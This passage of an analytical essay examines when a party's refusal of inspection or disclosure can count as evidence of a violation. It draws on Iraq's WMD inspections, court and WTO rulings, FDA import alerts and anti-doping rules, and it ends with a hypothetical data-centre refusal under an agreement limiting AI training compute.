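The US Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion written for the vice president's lawyer, rejected this reading on 7 December, the day before the declaration was due. John Yoo, who wrote it, concluded that a false statement or omission would by itself be a further breach. He cited American judges who had read "and" as "or" when the purpose of a text required it. His better argument was that the strict reading led to absurd results, because Iraq could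 submit an honest declaration and then turn inspectors away, or even attack them, without committing a further breach.

This argument shows that refusing inspectors had to be enough by itself, but not that an omission had to be. Requiring more than a gap in a long technical document before reopening a war would not be absurd, and American diplomats had told other governments that more was required. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war, describes a meeting of the Council's permanent members shortly before the vote. John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, told them that an omission "on its own would not constitute a material breach". Yet Yoo wrote a month later that nothing in the history of the negotiations supported the strict reading.

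Yoo also quoted the United Nations press release *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), which stated that any false statement or omission would count as a breach. He presented this as the Council's own statement, but the press release is marked as not an official record.

Another argument also leads to Yoo's conclusion. Paragraph 3 required an accurate and complete declaration, so a false one was also a failure to comply with the resolution. A single false declaration could therefore meet both conditions in paragraph 4, even on the strict reading. If so, Negroponte's assurance was wrong, and the governments that relied on it voted for a harsher text than they thought.

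The negotiators also fought over the wording of paragraph 4. An American draft would have sent breaches to the Council under paragraphs 11 "or" 12. France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, objected that this could let a member government report a breach without waiting for Blix, and that the Council might then receive conflicting reports. The sponsors changed the "or" to "and", but kept another "or" in paragraph 12, which British officials wanted so that a member state could still make a report. After the vote the Americans maintained that a report could come from a member state, while China, France and Russia issued a joint statement that mentioned reports only from the heads of the two inspectorates.

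### No "automaticity"

The main disagreement was over what would follow a breach. Negroponte told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, also promised that there was no automaticity and that the Council would discuss any further breach. Syria said it had voted in favour after receiving such reassurances.

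However, the sponsors had promised only a discussion, while many other governments expected a decision. Negroponte added that if the Council did not act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions itself. France had tried to insert wording under which Iraq's conduct would be a further breach only "when assessed by the Security Council". The final text made that conduct a breach immediately and left the assessment for later. Greenstock recalled that only Mexico said unequivocally that force would need a new Council decision.

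Two days after the vote, Kirgis (2002), in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, read the resolution to mean that no state could abandon the ceasefire over a reported breach before the Council had a chance to consider it. He pointed out that the resolution did not cover what would happen if the Council met and did nothing, or if a government thought Iraq was obstructing inspections and the inspectors disagreed.

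The Iraq Inquiry found that these gaps were "deliberate ambiguities" that the negotiators had created to get a unanimous vote. The text left unclear how serious a failure had to be to count as a material breach, who would decide that one had occurred, and whether force would need a second resolution. Greenstock told the Inquiry that the American and French positions had been irreconcilable and that diplomacy had produced a text that was "too clever for its own good".

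In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a second resolution. Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had ended the ceasefire and revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 had defined a breach in advance, but the Council had not agreed on who would decide whether Iraq had committed one, so the states accusing Iraq decided for themselves that it had.

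The accusers also treated stalling as proof of hidden weapons, a conclusion that paragraph 4 did not contain. Under the resolution, stalling was a breach of Iraq's duty to cooperate. On the day of the vote, President George W. Bush said that when Iraqi leaders stalled inspections, "it means they have something to hide".

### What the invaders found

The invaders found no stockpiles. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that it quickly became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. David Kay, who had photographed the trucks in 1991, told Congress that "we were all wrong". The nearly 5,000 chemical munitions that American forces recovered between 2004 and 2011 were remnants from the 1980s.

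It was sound to infer from Iraq's obstruction that it was hiding weapons in 1991, when Iraqis were driving nuclear equipment away from inspectors, and the inference still fitted the facts before Kamel defected in 1995. By 1998 Iraq had given up its weapons and most of its secrets but was obstructing inspectors more than ever, so its obstruction had become poor evidence of weapons.

The accusers made another mistake in 2002, when they gave Iraq almost no credit for admitting inspectors. That September, Iraq told the Council in writing that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it agreed to let the inspectors back. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the United States and Britain immediately discounted its denials and doubted the terms on which it would admit inspectors. They had some reason to, since Iraq had previously let inspectors work while deceiving them. But once a government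 treats both refusal and acceptance as signs of guilt, the inspected state cannot improve its position by admitting inspectors.

### Why Iraq kept obstructing

The best-known explanation, deterrence by doubt, is that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he might still have chemical weapons. The war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 makes this plausible, because Iraqi officials believed that chemical weapons had been essential to their survival in it. *Beware of Dog*, an essay on Iraqi bluffing, argues that any account of Iraq's weapons has to include that war. The strongest direct evidence is the FBI's notes of a conversation in June 2004, in which Saddam said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out.

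Saddam gave this account as a prisoner, after the event, and it concerned his refusal to let inspectors return after 1998. It does not explain why Iraq blocked them in 1996 or 1997. It is also odd for a bluffer to keep insisting, in public and to the Security Council, that he has no banned weapons. In *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), a chapter based partly on Saddam's recordings of his meetings, Pauly found no new evidence for deterrence by doubt. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an unarmed state can have good reason to keep an enemy guessing, but that does not establish that Saddam was doing so.

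A second explanation is that Iraq was protecting Saddam's security services. By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was looking for Iraq's weapons and also investigating how Iraq had hidden them. That investigation led to the organisations that had hidden the weapons, which also guarded Saddam against coups and assassination. The pattern of obstruction that Coe and Vaynman described supports this explanation, since the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 were largely about "sensitive" and "presidential" sites.

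Saddam's fear was reasonable. American officials were trying to remove him, and the inspection teams included Americans. Iraq was intercepting the inspectors' telephone calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. After the inspectors left, news reports alleged that the United States had used their work to gather intelligence for its own purposes. This fear explains Iraq's obstruction well in the late 1990s but poorly in 1991, when the cargo on the trucks was reason enough to block the inspectors.

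In *Cheater's Dilemma*, which covers the whole period, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that revealing more about past weapons exposed Iraq's earlier lies and made an end to sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. She drew on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists, Iraqi officials and the UN staff they dealt with. In one record from late 1991, Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's most senior ministers, warned his colleagues that Iraq was collapsing and asked for ideas for ending the sanctions. The government badly wanted them lifted, but it would have had to disclose atrocities, including the use of chemical and biological weapons on political prisoners.

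The same records show a government that struggled to carry out its own decisions. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but his officials still acted as if they had something to hide. In her lecture, Braut-Hegghammer described ministers who spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate, assuring them that the order was genuine and that there would be war if they disobeyed. Some Iraqis hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no weapons.

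A serious problem for any inference from obstruction is that it usually assumes the person obstructing inspectors is following orders from the country's leaders. An inspector who found a centrifuge design under a flower bed, for example, would naturally have taken it as a sign of government policy, even if whoever hid it had acted without orders.

Pauly accepts much of this account but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, the larger problem was that the United States never convinced Iraq that compliance would be rewarded. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He was exaggerating, since Iraq was still hiding a great deal, but later events made his complaint more reasonable. In April 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, declared that the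 United States opposed lifting the sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed, and clearly implied that they would stay in place until Saddam lost power. Pauly shows that Iraq made fewer concessions as its leaders lost hope of ending the sanctions.

The explanations are compatible, and different ones fit different years. In 1991 Iraq had weapons programmes to hide and hoped to resume them. After 1995 the cheater's dilemma and the danger inspections posed to Saddam's security services explain most of its conduct, and deterrence by doubt may have helped to keep inspectors out after 1998. Inspectors would have had difficulty telling these motives apart, because Iraq's conduct would have looked much the same to them in each case.

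### What a burden-of-proof rule needs

Putting the burden of proof on Iraq achieved a great deal, although Iraq had no way to meet that burden. The threat of sanctions and war led Saddam to destroy his weapons, and the IAEA removed all known material that Iraq could have used in a nuclear bomb. Pauly calls Iraq a case of successful nonproliferation. In 1999 a UN panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated".

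A state can meet a burden of proof only if it knows what would count as proof. Resolution 687 required Iraq to show that nothing remained, which no country can fully do. The 1999 panel conceded that certainty was unattainable and proposed that inspectors focus on a few important open questions, backed by monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive than before. This would have been a better rule from the start. Inspectors can ask a state to account for each missile engine that import records show it bought, and they can accept wreckage, invoices and consistent testimony when the engine is gone. They also need to decide in advance how large a gap in the accounting they will tolerate. Monitoring can then guard against the possibility that some of the unaccounted-for items still exist.

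Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC in December 1999, required inspectors to list the main disarmament tasks that remained. It also offered to suspend sanctions in return for cooperation, which is easier to show than complete disarmament. But Iraq rejected the resolution, which, as the Iraq Inquiry noted, did not clearly define cooperation and still offered no certainty that the sanctions would end.

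Governments that want to punish the state for other reasons must not be able to withhold the reward. The United States had many grievances against Saddam besides his weapons, and it could block the lifting of sanctions over any of them. One remedy is to have sanctions lapse once the inspectors certify that the state has completed its tasks, unless the Council votes to keep them. This would give the inspectors a great deal of power, and governments that distrusted their judgement would probably want a way to restore sanctions quickly. The Council did nearly the opposite in June 1997, when it punished Iraq's obstruction by suspending the sanctions reviews. Iraq blocked access to more sites that autumn.

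A state that has already lied also needs a chance to correct the record without making its position worse. Blix tried to give Iraq that chance in 1991. According to Braut-Hegghammer, he suggested to Iraqi officials that they had perhaps misread resolution 687 and could still declare their nuclear equipment. A formal amnesty for late declarations would have made the offer more credible, but it would have needed a deadline. Without one, a cheater could wait for inspectors to find something before admitting to it, which is roughly what Iraq did.

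Inspection must also be kept separate from espionage, or an innocent state will have a good reason to refuse it. This is hard because inspectors looking for hidden sites depend on intelligence from governments. When the UN designed UNMOVIC, it tried to make intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. It also recruited its own staff instead of borrowing them from member states. Resolution 1441 kept this approach, inviting governments to recommend sites to visit and people to interview while having the inspectors report the results to the Council.

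One-way intelligence sharing does not remove the risk entirely, because anything the inspectors report to the Council reaches its members. Inspectors can reduce the risk by reporting whether a site complies without describing its layout or guards.

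## Adverse inference in courts and tribunals

The governments that accused Iraq had no settled rules for interpreting its obstruction. Over three centuries, judges have worked out fairly detailed rules for when withholding evidence should count against a party.

In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop for valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stone while pretending to weigh it, offered the boy three halfpence and, when he refused, returned the empty socket. The boy sued, and the goldsmith did not produce the stone. Jewellers testified to the value of the finest stone that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury to "presume the strongest against him" unless the goldsmith produced the stone and showed that it was not of the finest quality, and the jury awarded the price of the finest stone.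 The case remains a leading authority mainly for its ruling on finders' rights, as the Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* points out.

Strictly speaking, the Chief Justice applied a rebuttable presumption rather than an adverse inference. His rule kept the goldsmith from gaining by hiding the stone. It was not an estimate of the stone's likely value, since most stones are not of the finest quality. Under the rule, a goldsmith with an ordinary stone would produce it and pay less, just as Grossman's sellers label their boxes of apples. The jury presumed only the stone's quality. The boy had already proved that the stone existed and that the shop had taken it, and the socket limited how big it could have been.

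### Mines in the Corfu Channel

International judges have been more cautious. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines, and Britain could not search Albania's records or question its coastguards. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but its main witness did not convince the judges.

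The International Court of Justice (1949) held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved that it knew about the mines there nor shifted the burden of proof. But Albania could not simply plead ignorance. Because its control kept Britain from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

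Albania had been watching the strait closely, and its gunners fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. After British minesweepers found the minefield that November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it never opened an investigation. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours within view of Albanian lookout posts. Albania let the experts visit the coast, where they sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the posts on a moonless night. Observers on shore saw and heard it clearly.

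By 11 votes to 5, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned the ships. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, argued that accepting such indirect evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof. The argument has some merit, since Albania lost partly because it could not explain its own behaviour. But Britain still had to establish that pattern of behaviour, and much of the proof came from the experts' visit, which Albania allowed.

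### The missing British orders

Albania complained in turn that the British ships had been on a mission to intimidate it, not on an innocent passage, the peaceful transit that a coastal state has to allow. A report by one of the captains mentioned naval orders labelled XCU. Article 49 of the Court's Statute lets the Court call for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but does not specify what should follow from one. When the Court called for the orders, Britain withheld them, pleading naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The Court judged the passage by what the ships had done, drew no further conclusion from the refusal, and ruled for Britain by 14 votes to 2.

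Carty (2004), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, published the orders from the British archives, along with officials' arguments about whether to disclose them. The orders described the voyage as a test of Albania's reactions, and the navy had selected targets on shore to bombard if Albania opened fire. Hartley Shawcross, the attorney general, at first favoured disclosure because the implications of refusing might be "even more sinister" than the contents. Two weeks later he had decided the orders would probably cost Britain its damages. The Admiralty advised that it was safer to let the judges infer Britain's intentions from the ships' conduct, and the prime minister agreed. According to Carty, the officials were worried about losing the case, not about security. Decades later the government was still withholding more than 100 items about the case from the public, according to a question recorded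 in Hansard (1981).

The Court would have been right to infer that the orders were damaging, but it might have been wrong to infer further that the passage was unlawful, because it also held that Britain was entitled to test Albania's attitude. For that reason, Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary. A party may hide a document because it fears how a judge will read it, even if the document would not have made it lose the case.

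The strongest defense of the Court's treatment of the refusal is that the Court had good direct evidence of how the ships had sailed. Its reliance on the British agent's statement that the orders applied only if Albania fired is harder to defend, because nobody outside the British government could check that statement. A tribunal that excuses a refusal should at least ignore the refusing party's account of the evidence it withheld.

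Britain did lose on its November 1946 minesweep of the strait, which it carried out against Albania's clearly expressed wishes. It argued that it had to secure the evidence before anyone removed it. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only the most powerful states would be able to use a right to seize evidence abroad. It still relied on the mines the sweep had found. The ruling leaves inference as one of the few lawful responses when a state will not hand over evidence on its territory.

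### Canada's aircraft loans

Fifty years later the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, considered a more direct refusal. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional aircraft. Part of the case concerned a loan from Canada's state export lender for a sale to ASA, an American airline. The loan was a subsidy only if its terms were better than the market's. The panel that first heard the case asked Canada for the terms, and Canada refused.

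Canada gave two reasons. It argued that Brazil first had to present a prima facie case, one strong enough to win if unanswered. The Appellate Body replied that a panel may need the missing information to decide whether such a case exists, and that the accused government cannot make that decision itself. Canada also argued that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. But Canada had proposed those procedures, the panel had made only one change to them, and Canada later asked the Appellate Body to adopt the same ones for the appeal.

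The Appellate Body ruled that governments have a legal duty to answer a panel's requests, even though the relevant rule uses only the word "should". It also ruled that any panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal. The inference must follow reasonably from all the facts, including the refusal, and the Appellate Body stressed that it is not a punishment.

Brazil still lost this part of the case. The panel had declined to infer a subsidy because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was made at below-market rates. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" otherwise, but it did not think the panel had erred in law, so the claim remained unproven. It advised future panels to warn governments that a refusal could count against them.

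In both leading cases, the tribunal had the power to respond to a withheld document, but the party that withheld it won on that point. The judges avoided the risk of a false finding, but they gave later litigants little reason to fear refusing to produce documents.

### "Facts available" in trade investigations

Officials who investigate dumping can be much tougher. Dumping usually means selling goods abroad for less than at home, and an importing country may charge extra duties to offset it. The officials need the foreign company's prices and costs, which they have no power to seize. If the company withholds them, the officials may decide the case on the "facts available", including figures from the domestic competitors that asked for the investigation.

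Those competitors have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Under an annex to the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, officials should therefore specify in detail what they want and warn the company what will happen if it does not answer. They should use any information from the company that is timely and verifiable, even if imperfect, and if they reject some of it, they should explain why and let the company respond. They should use secondary sources with "special circumspection" and, where practicable, check them against independent ones such as customs statistics. The annex also provides that a company that does not cooperate may get a less favourable result.

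Suppose a steel company exports at $500 a tonne and will not reveal its home price. Its competitors allege that it charges $700 at home, which would justify a duty of 40%. Published price lists suggest a price nearer $600, which would justify 20%. Officials may not choose $700 merely because the company refused to answer. The trade lawyer Ramanujan (2015) explains in *US-Carbon Steel (India) (DS436), and US-CVD (China) (DS437)* that the Appellate Body has ruled that the chosen facts must reasonably replace the missing ones, and that non-cooperation cannot itself be the basis for a finding. Officials must weigh all the substantiated facts and explain their choice, though they may take into account that the company knew the consequences of refusing. Ramanujan, who represented a party in one of the two disputes, adds that the Appellate Body did not apply this standard to the facts of either,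 so officials had no example of a sufficient explanation.

The limits protect companies from arbitrary duties but weaken their incentive to cooperate. If a company's true home price is $680, its records would justify a 36% duty, so it does better to stay silent and accept a lower duty based on $600. The goldsmith in Armory could not gain this way, because the jury assumed that the missing jewel was the most valuable one that would fit the socket.

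American officials have often preferred something closer to the *Armory* rule. In a case on Indian steel plate, the Commerce Department selected the highest figure as the facts available (Federal Register, 2003). Third World Network reported that in 2017 the Appellate Body found that the United States applied "adverse facts available" as a general policy, but declined to rule on whether the policy was legal. It remains unsettled when a less favourable result becomes a punishment.

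Officials can also lose the right to use "facts available" because of their own conduct. In a dispute between South Korea and the United States, a WTO panel found that the US Commerce Department had failed to address reporting difficulties that Hyundai Steel had repeatedly raised. The panel described cooperation as a two-way process and ruled that the department could not use facts available for the sales in question.

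### Conditions for an adverse inference

No single ruling sets out a complete test, but most of the reasoning reduces to six conditions. Each addresses a way a tribunal could mistake an innocent refusal for evidence of a violation.

| Condition | Innocent explanation or error it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The party controlled the evidence | It did not have the evidence and could not get it | Canada never denied having the loan terms |
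| Someone asked for it clearly | It misunderstood the request | Hyundai Steel did not get the guidance it needed |
| It had a duty to produce it | It was using a right to refuse | The Appellate Body treated "should" as a duty |
| It gave no good reason | It was protecting a lawful secret or faced a real obstacle | Canada rejected safeguards based on its own proposal |
| The inference fits the other evidence | The missing item would have shown something else | The socket limited the size of the stone |
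| It received a warning | It did not realise what refusing would cost | The anti-dumping annex tells officials to warn companies |

Most of the conditions make a refusal more informative by reducing the number of compliant parties that would refuse. The requirement that the inference fit the other evidence also limits what the tribunal may conclude. A refusal to show one loan agreement might support a finding about that loan, but not about every loan the bank has made.

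The parties in *Canada – Aircraft* disagreed about how much other evidence an accuser needs for an adverse inference. Canada argued that the accuser must first make a prima facie case. That would make the inference nearly useless, because an accuser with a prima facie case already wins unless the accused rebuts it effectively. But if the accuser needs no evidence, a government can make an accusation at random and wait for a refusal. A sensible rule between these two would require enough evidence to make the violation a serious possibility and to show what the missing item would probably reveal.

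### When the evidence no longer exists

American federal courts used to disagree about how to treat a party that had lost or destroyed its records. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, several appeals courts had held that negligent destruction could be enough for an adverse inference.

A new version of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) ended that disagreement for electronic data in December 2015. It applies when a party should have preserved data for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace what it lost. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. But the judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data before presuming that the data was unfavourable or telling the jury that it may or must presume this. Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court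 reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery* quotes the drafting committee's note, which says that even gross negligence "does not logically support" the inference. A careless company loses helpful emails as easily as harmful ones, so the loss is weak evidence of what the emails contained.

*Unintentional Consequences*, by FBT Gibbons, describes a Maryland case in which the judge found "obvious deficiencies" in how a defendant had preserved its data but no intent to deprive the other party of it, and ordered only lesser remedies. By contrast, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, District of Minnesota (2019) recommended an adverse-inference instruction against a defendant that had intentionally destroyed email backup tapes it knew were harmful.

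Allman (2020) notes that the requirement of intent makes adverse-inference instructions harder to obtain, and that some critics have called it the "end of sanctions". A party that destroys its records may also destroy the evidence of why it did so. *Armory* placed that risk on the goldsmith, who would have had to pay for the finest stone even if he had honestly mislaid an ordinary one.

The rule is more lenient towards a party that lost its data than towards one that still has the data and refuses to hand it over. As Florida Justice summarises, other parts of Rule 37 let judges treat disputed facts as established when a party resists disclosure, without applying the "intent to deprive" test. A similar distinction would suit an inspection agreement. A state that withholds records it still has can end the dispute at any time by letting inspectors see them. If the records are gone, inspectors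 need to know when they disappeared, who knew and whether other records disappeared too.

### Self-incrimination, secrecy and biased judges

The privilege against self-incrimination is a weaker objection to adverse inference when the party refusing is a state rather than a person. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to treat a defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt, but that rule protects individuals from governments that can imprison them. A state that signs an inspection agreement has consented to supply evidence and faces sanctions at worst. Even for individuals the privilege has limits, since American courts allow adverse inferences from silence in civil cases and many countries penalise drivers who refuse an alcohol test. The objection has more force for a technician who might confess to a crime by answering an inspector's questions. An agreement could let the technician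 stay silent and hold only the state responsible for producing the records.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, since compliant states have real secrets to protect. But a tribunal that always accepts this excuse encourages states to withhold entire documents, as Britain withheld the XCU orders from the Court even though British officials had discussed disclosing them without the most sensitive passages. A tribunal can ask for an edited copy, or appoint a trusted expert to read the original and answer one agreed question about it. If the state refuses both, the tribunal can discount the excuse. If a secret is too sensitive for any outside expert to see safely, the tribunal should draw a weaker inference or none.

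The hardest objection to answer is that arms control disputes rarely have a neutral judge. For example, governments make the IAEA's findings, and some of those governments are rivals or allies of the accused state. The conditions for an adverse inference give the accused state little protection if the accuser decides whether its own request was clear and whether the accused state's excuse was adequate.

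Trade law offers a partial answer. The officials who decide on the facts available work for the importing country, so they are hardly neutral. But they must publish their reasoning, and the exporter's government can ask a WTO panel to check whether the facts they chose could reasonably replace the missing ones. An inspection agreement could let a political council make the first decision and a small panel of outsiders review it. States might still refuse to accept the panel's ruling, and they can also disable the panel itself. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its ability to hear appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Without outside review, a council would do better to find only that the state breached its duty to give access.

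### A refusal at a data centre

A hypothetical agreement forbids AI training runs of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and requires data centres to keep logs of their computing jobs for a year. One declared centre has 20,000 chips, and its power meters show that it ran near full load for six weeks. The operator says the centre was answering customers' queries, which the agreement allows.

The inspectors ask for the logs from those six weeks. They offer to read them at the site with customers' names masked, and give the government ten days to reply. They warn it in writing that a review panel may infer from a refusal that the logs record a forbidden run. The government cites its customers' privacy, rejects the masking and proposes no alternative.

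Most of the conditions are easy to check. The operator had to keep the logs, and the government can legally compel it to produce them. The request named particular records and dates, the agreement created a duty to provide them, and the government received a warning. Customer privacy is a poor excuse because masking would have protected it.

It is less clear whether the inference fits the other evidence, because heavy customer use can draw as much power as a training run. Network traffic could help distinguish the two, since a centre that answers millions of queries sends and receives data all day, while one that is training a model may exchange very little. The inference fits well if traffic was close to zero for the six weeks, but the panel should hesitate to draw it if traffic was heavy.

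The chips limit the size of the possible run, as the socket limited the size of the jewel in *Armory*. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the whole centre could have performed about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in six weeks. A panel that followed *Armory* would presume a run of that size. One that followed the trade rules would adjust the estimate to the meter readings. If those showed that the centre had operated at half capacity for two of the six weeks, the estimate would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵. Both figures are above the limit. But if the agreement had set the limit at 10²⁶, even the largest possible run would be legal, and the refusal could not support a finding that this centre, on its own, had broken the limit.

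The offer of masking can also make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose that, given the power and traffic data, a violation is as likely as not, and that 80% of violators would refuse the request with or without masking. If masking cuts the share of compliant governments that would refuse from 20% to 5%, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 94% instead of 80%.

If the government instead replies that the logs no longer exist, the panel must find out what happened to them. Deleting them the night after the request arrived would justify the same inference as a refusal, or a stronger one. If a software fault erased the logs of several data centres months before anyone asked questions, the panel should find that the operator broke its duty to keep records but should not presume that a forbidden run took place. It could still order the operator to store future logs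 where the inspectors can protect them from deletion.

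## Penalties that follow from refusal automatically

An automatic penalty punishes the refusal itself, which avoids the risk of wrongly inferring that the refusing party was hiding something. American drug law works this way, as do anti-doping rules in sport and a 2020 law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The UN Security Council included a related procedure in its endorsement of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but that procedure could be triggered by more than turning inspectors away.

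### Medicine from a closed factory

Under section 501(j) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if its factory obstructs an FDA inspection. Buyers can't tell from a bottle whether the factory kept its equipment clean, so they have to rely on inspectors to check.

According to Import Alert 66-79 (FDA, 2026), the FDA puts a foreign drug factory that refuses an inspection on a "Red List", after which American border staff may detain its shipments without examining them. The factory generally stays on the list until the FDA has completed an inspection. Its owner can send in reports from private inspectors, but the agency uses them only to decide how soon to send its own. An importer can try to free a single shipment with evidence that the drugs do not appear adulterated. A clean laboratory test would presumably not be enough, because the refusal itself makes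 the drugs count as adulterated, whatever they contain.

This rule would be hard to defend as an inference about quality. According to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, 94% of the factories in its catalogue needed no action, or only voluntary corrections, after their latest inspection. If the other 6% were four times as likely to refuse inspection, they would still make up only about 20% of the factories that refuse, and the ban would mostly keep out sound medicine. The rule is much easier to defend as a condition of sale, since companies that don't want to be inspected by the FDA can sell outside the United States.

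In fiscal 2023 the FDA added 93 companies to its import alerts for reasons of drug quality. Of these, 48 had refused to answer a request for records, which the agency can make instead of visiting. Another 24 sent records that showed serious faults. Companies seem to turn inspectors away in person much less often. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) found that only four of 135 warning letters that followed inspections went to companies that had refused entry or restricted access. According to *Three FDA Warning Letters due to Unanswered Requests for Records*, one Chinese manufacturer told the agency that it was "not prepared to allow the FDA to audit and inspect", and the FDA put all the company's drugs on the Red List.

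In practice, the penalty is less automatic than it appears in the statute. On 15 March 2024, people at an Indian drug factory refused to let FDA inspectors in. They relented five days later but still held back equipment logbooks and test data. In its warning letter, *Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2025), the FDA said only that the company's drugs "may be deemed adulterated". The agency blocked the company's products in January 2025, ten months after the refusal, but it used a different import alert, for firms with poor manufacturing practices. Although the refusal was clear, the FDA chose to act on the faults it found once inside.

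Refusals at the gate may become more common, because the FDA announced in May 2025 that it would conduct more of its foreign inspections without notice, and a guard who isn't expecting inspectors is more likely to turn them away. This is a good reason for the agency to keep some discretion, even though the statute requires no evidence of bad faith.

### Athletes who avoid the tester

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, defines doping as any of eleven violations. Article 2.3 makes evading, refusing or failing to take a test one of them, so an athlete who refuses a test has committed doping by definition, even with no banned substance in their body.

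The anti-doping organisation must prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard above the balance of probability but below proof beyond reasonable doubt. It must prove that the athlete avoided the test, but not that the athlete took anything. An athlete who refused after proper notification has a defence if they can show a "compelling justification". Under the code, this defence does not apply to evasion, such as hiding from a tester to avoid being notified.

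Athletes can also avoid tests without meeting a tester. Leading competitors belong to a testing pool and must report where they will be so that testers can visit unannounced. Under Article 2.4, a total of three missed tests or reporting failures within twelve months is a violation.

Three missed visits are much stronger evidence of doping than one. Suppose testers visit six times a year, an honest but forgetful athlete misses 5% of visits at random, and a doper dodges half of them. About 26% of honest athletes would miss at least one visit in a year, compared with 98% of dopers, a likelihood ratio below 4. Only about 0.2% of honest athletes would miss three or more, compared with 66% of dopers, a ratio of nearly 300. Repetition is much more informative here than when a state repeatedly refuses inspection, because an honest athlete's missed visits are closer to chance events, though a badly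 organised athlete may still miss three in a row.

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2020), which applies until the end of 2026, sets these bans for a first offence:

| Violation | Usual ban | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test for a substance such as a steroid | 4 years | 2 years if the athlete proves it was not intentional |
| Positive test for a "specified" substance, which an athlete is more likely to have taken for other reasons | 2 years | 4 years if the organisation proves intent |
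| Evading or refusing a test | 4 years | 2 to 4 years in exceptional circumstances |
| Failing to submit to a test | 4 years | 2 years if the athlete proves it was not intentional |
| Three missed tests or reporting failures | 2 years | As little as 1 year if the athlete was less at fault |

Athletes who test positive through little or no fault of their own can get even shorter bans, or none. A steroid user gains nothing by refusing a test, since the usual ban is four years either way and the test might miss the drug. An athlete who took a specified substance does worse by refusing. The missed-test rule weakens this deterrent. Unless the organisation can prove deliberate evasion, a steroid user who manages to be out when the tester calls can miss two tests in a year without penalty, and a third brings a ban half as long as the one for refusing.

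The 2027 edition keeps both offences, but it does not treat an athlete's mere failure to cooperate with an investigation as tampering. The sport's own rules may still punish that failure.

These rules penalize some athletes whom nobody accuses of taking drugs. The American sprinter Christian Coleman, then the world champion at 100 metres, missed the Tokyo Olympics because of whereabouts failures. The tribunal that first banned him stressed there was no suggestion he had ever used a prohibited substance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one thinks it would harm sport if champions could skip tests without consequence, and sports authorities have decided it would do a lot of harm.

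### Chinese audits and American stock exchanges

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 is a more useful precedent for treaties than the rules for factories and athletes, which are weak compared with the bodies that inspect them. The Act targeted a major power's policy, and the policy changed.

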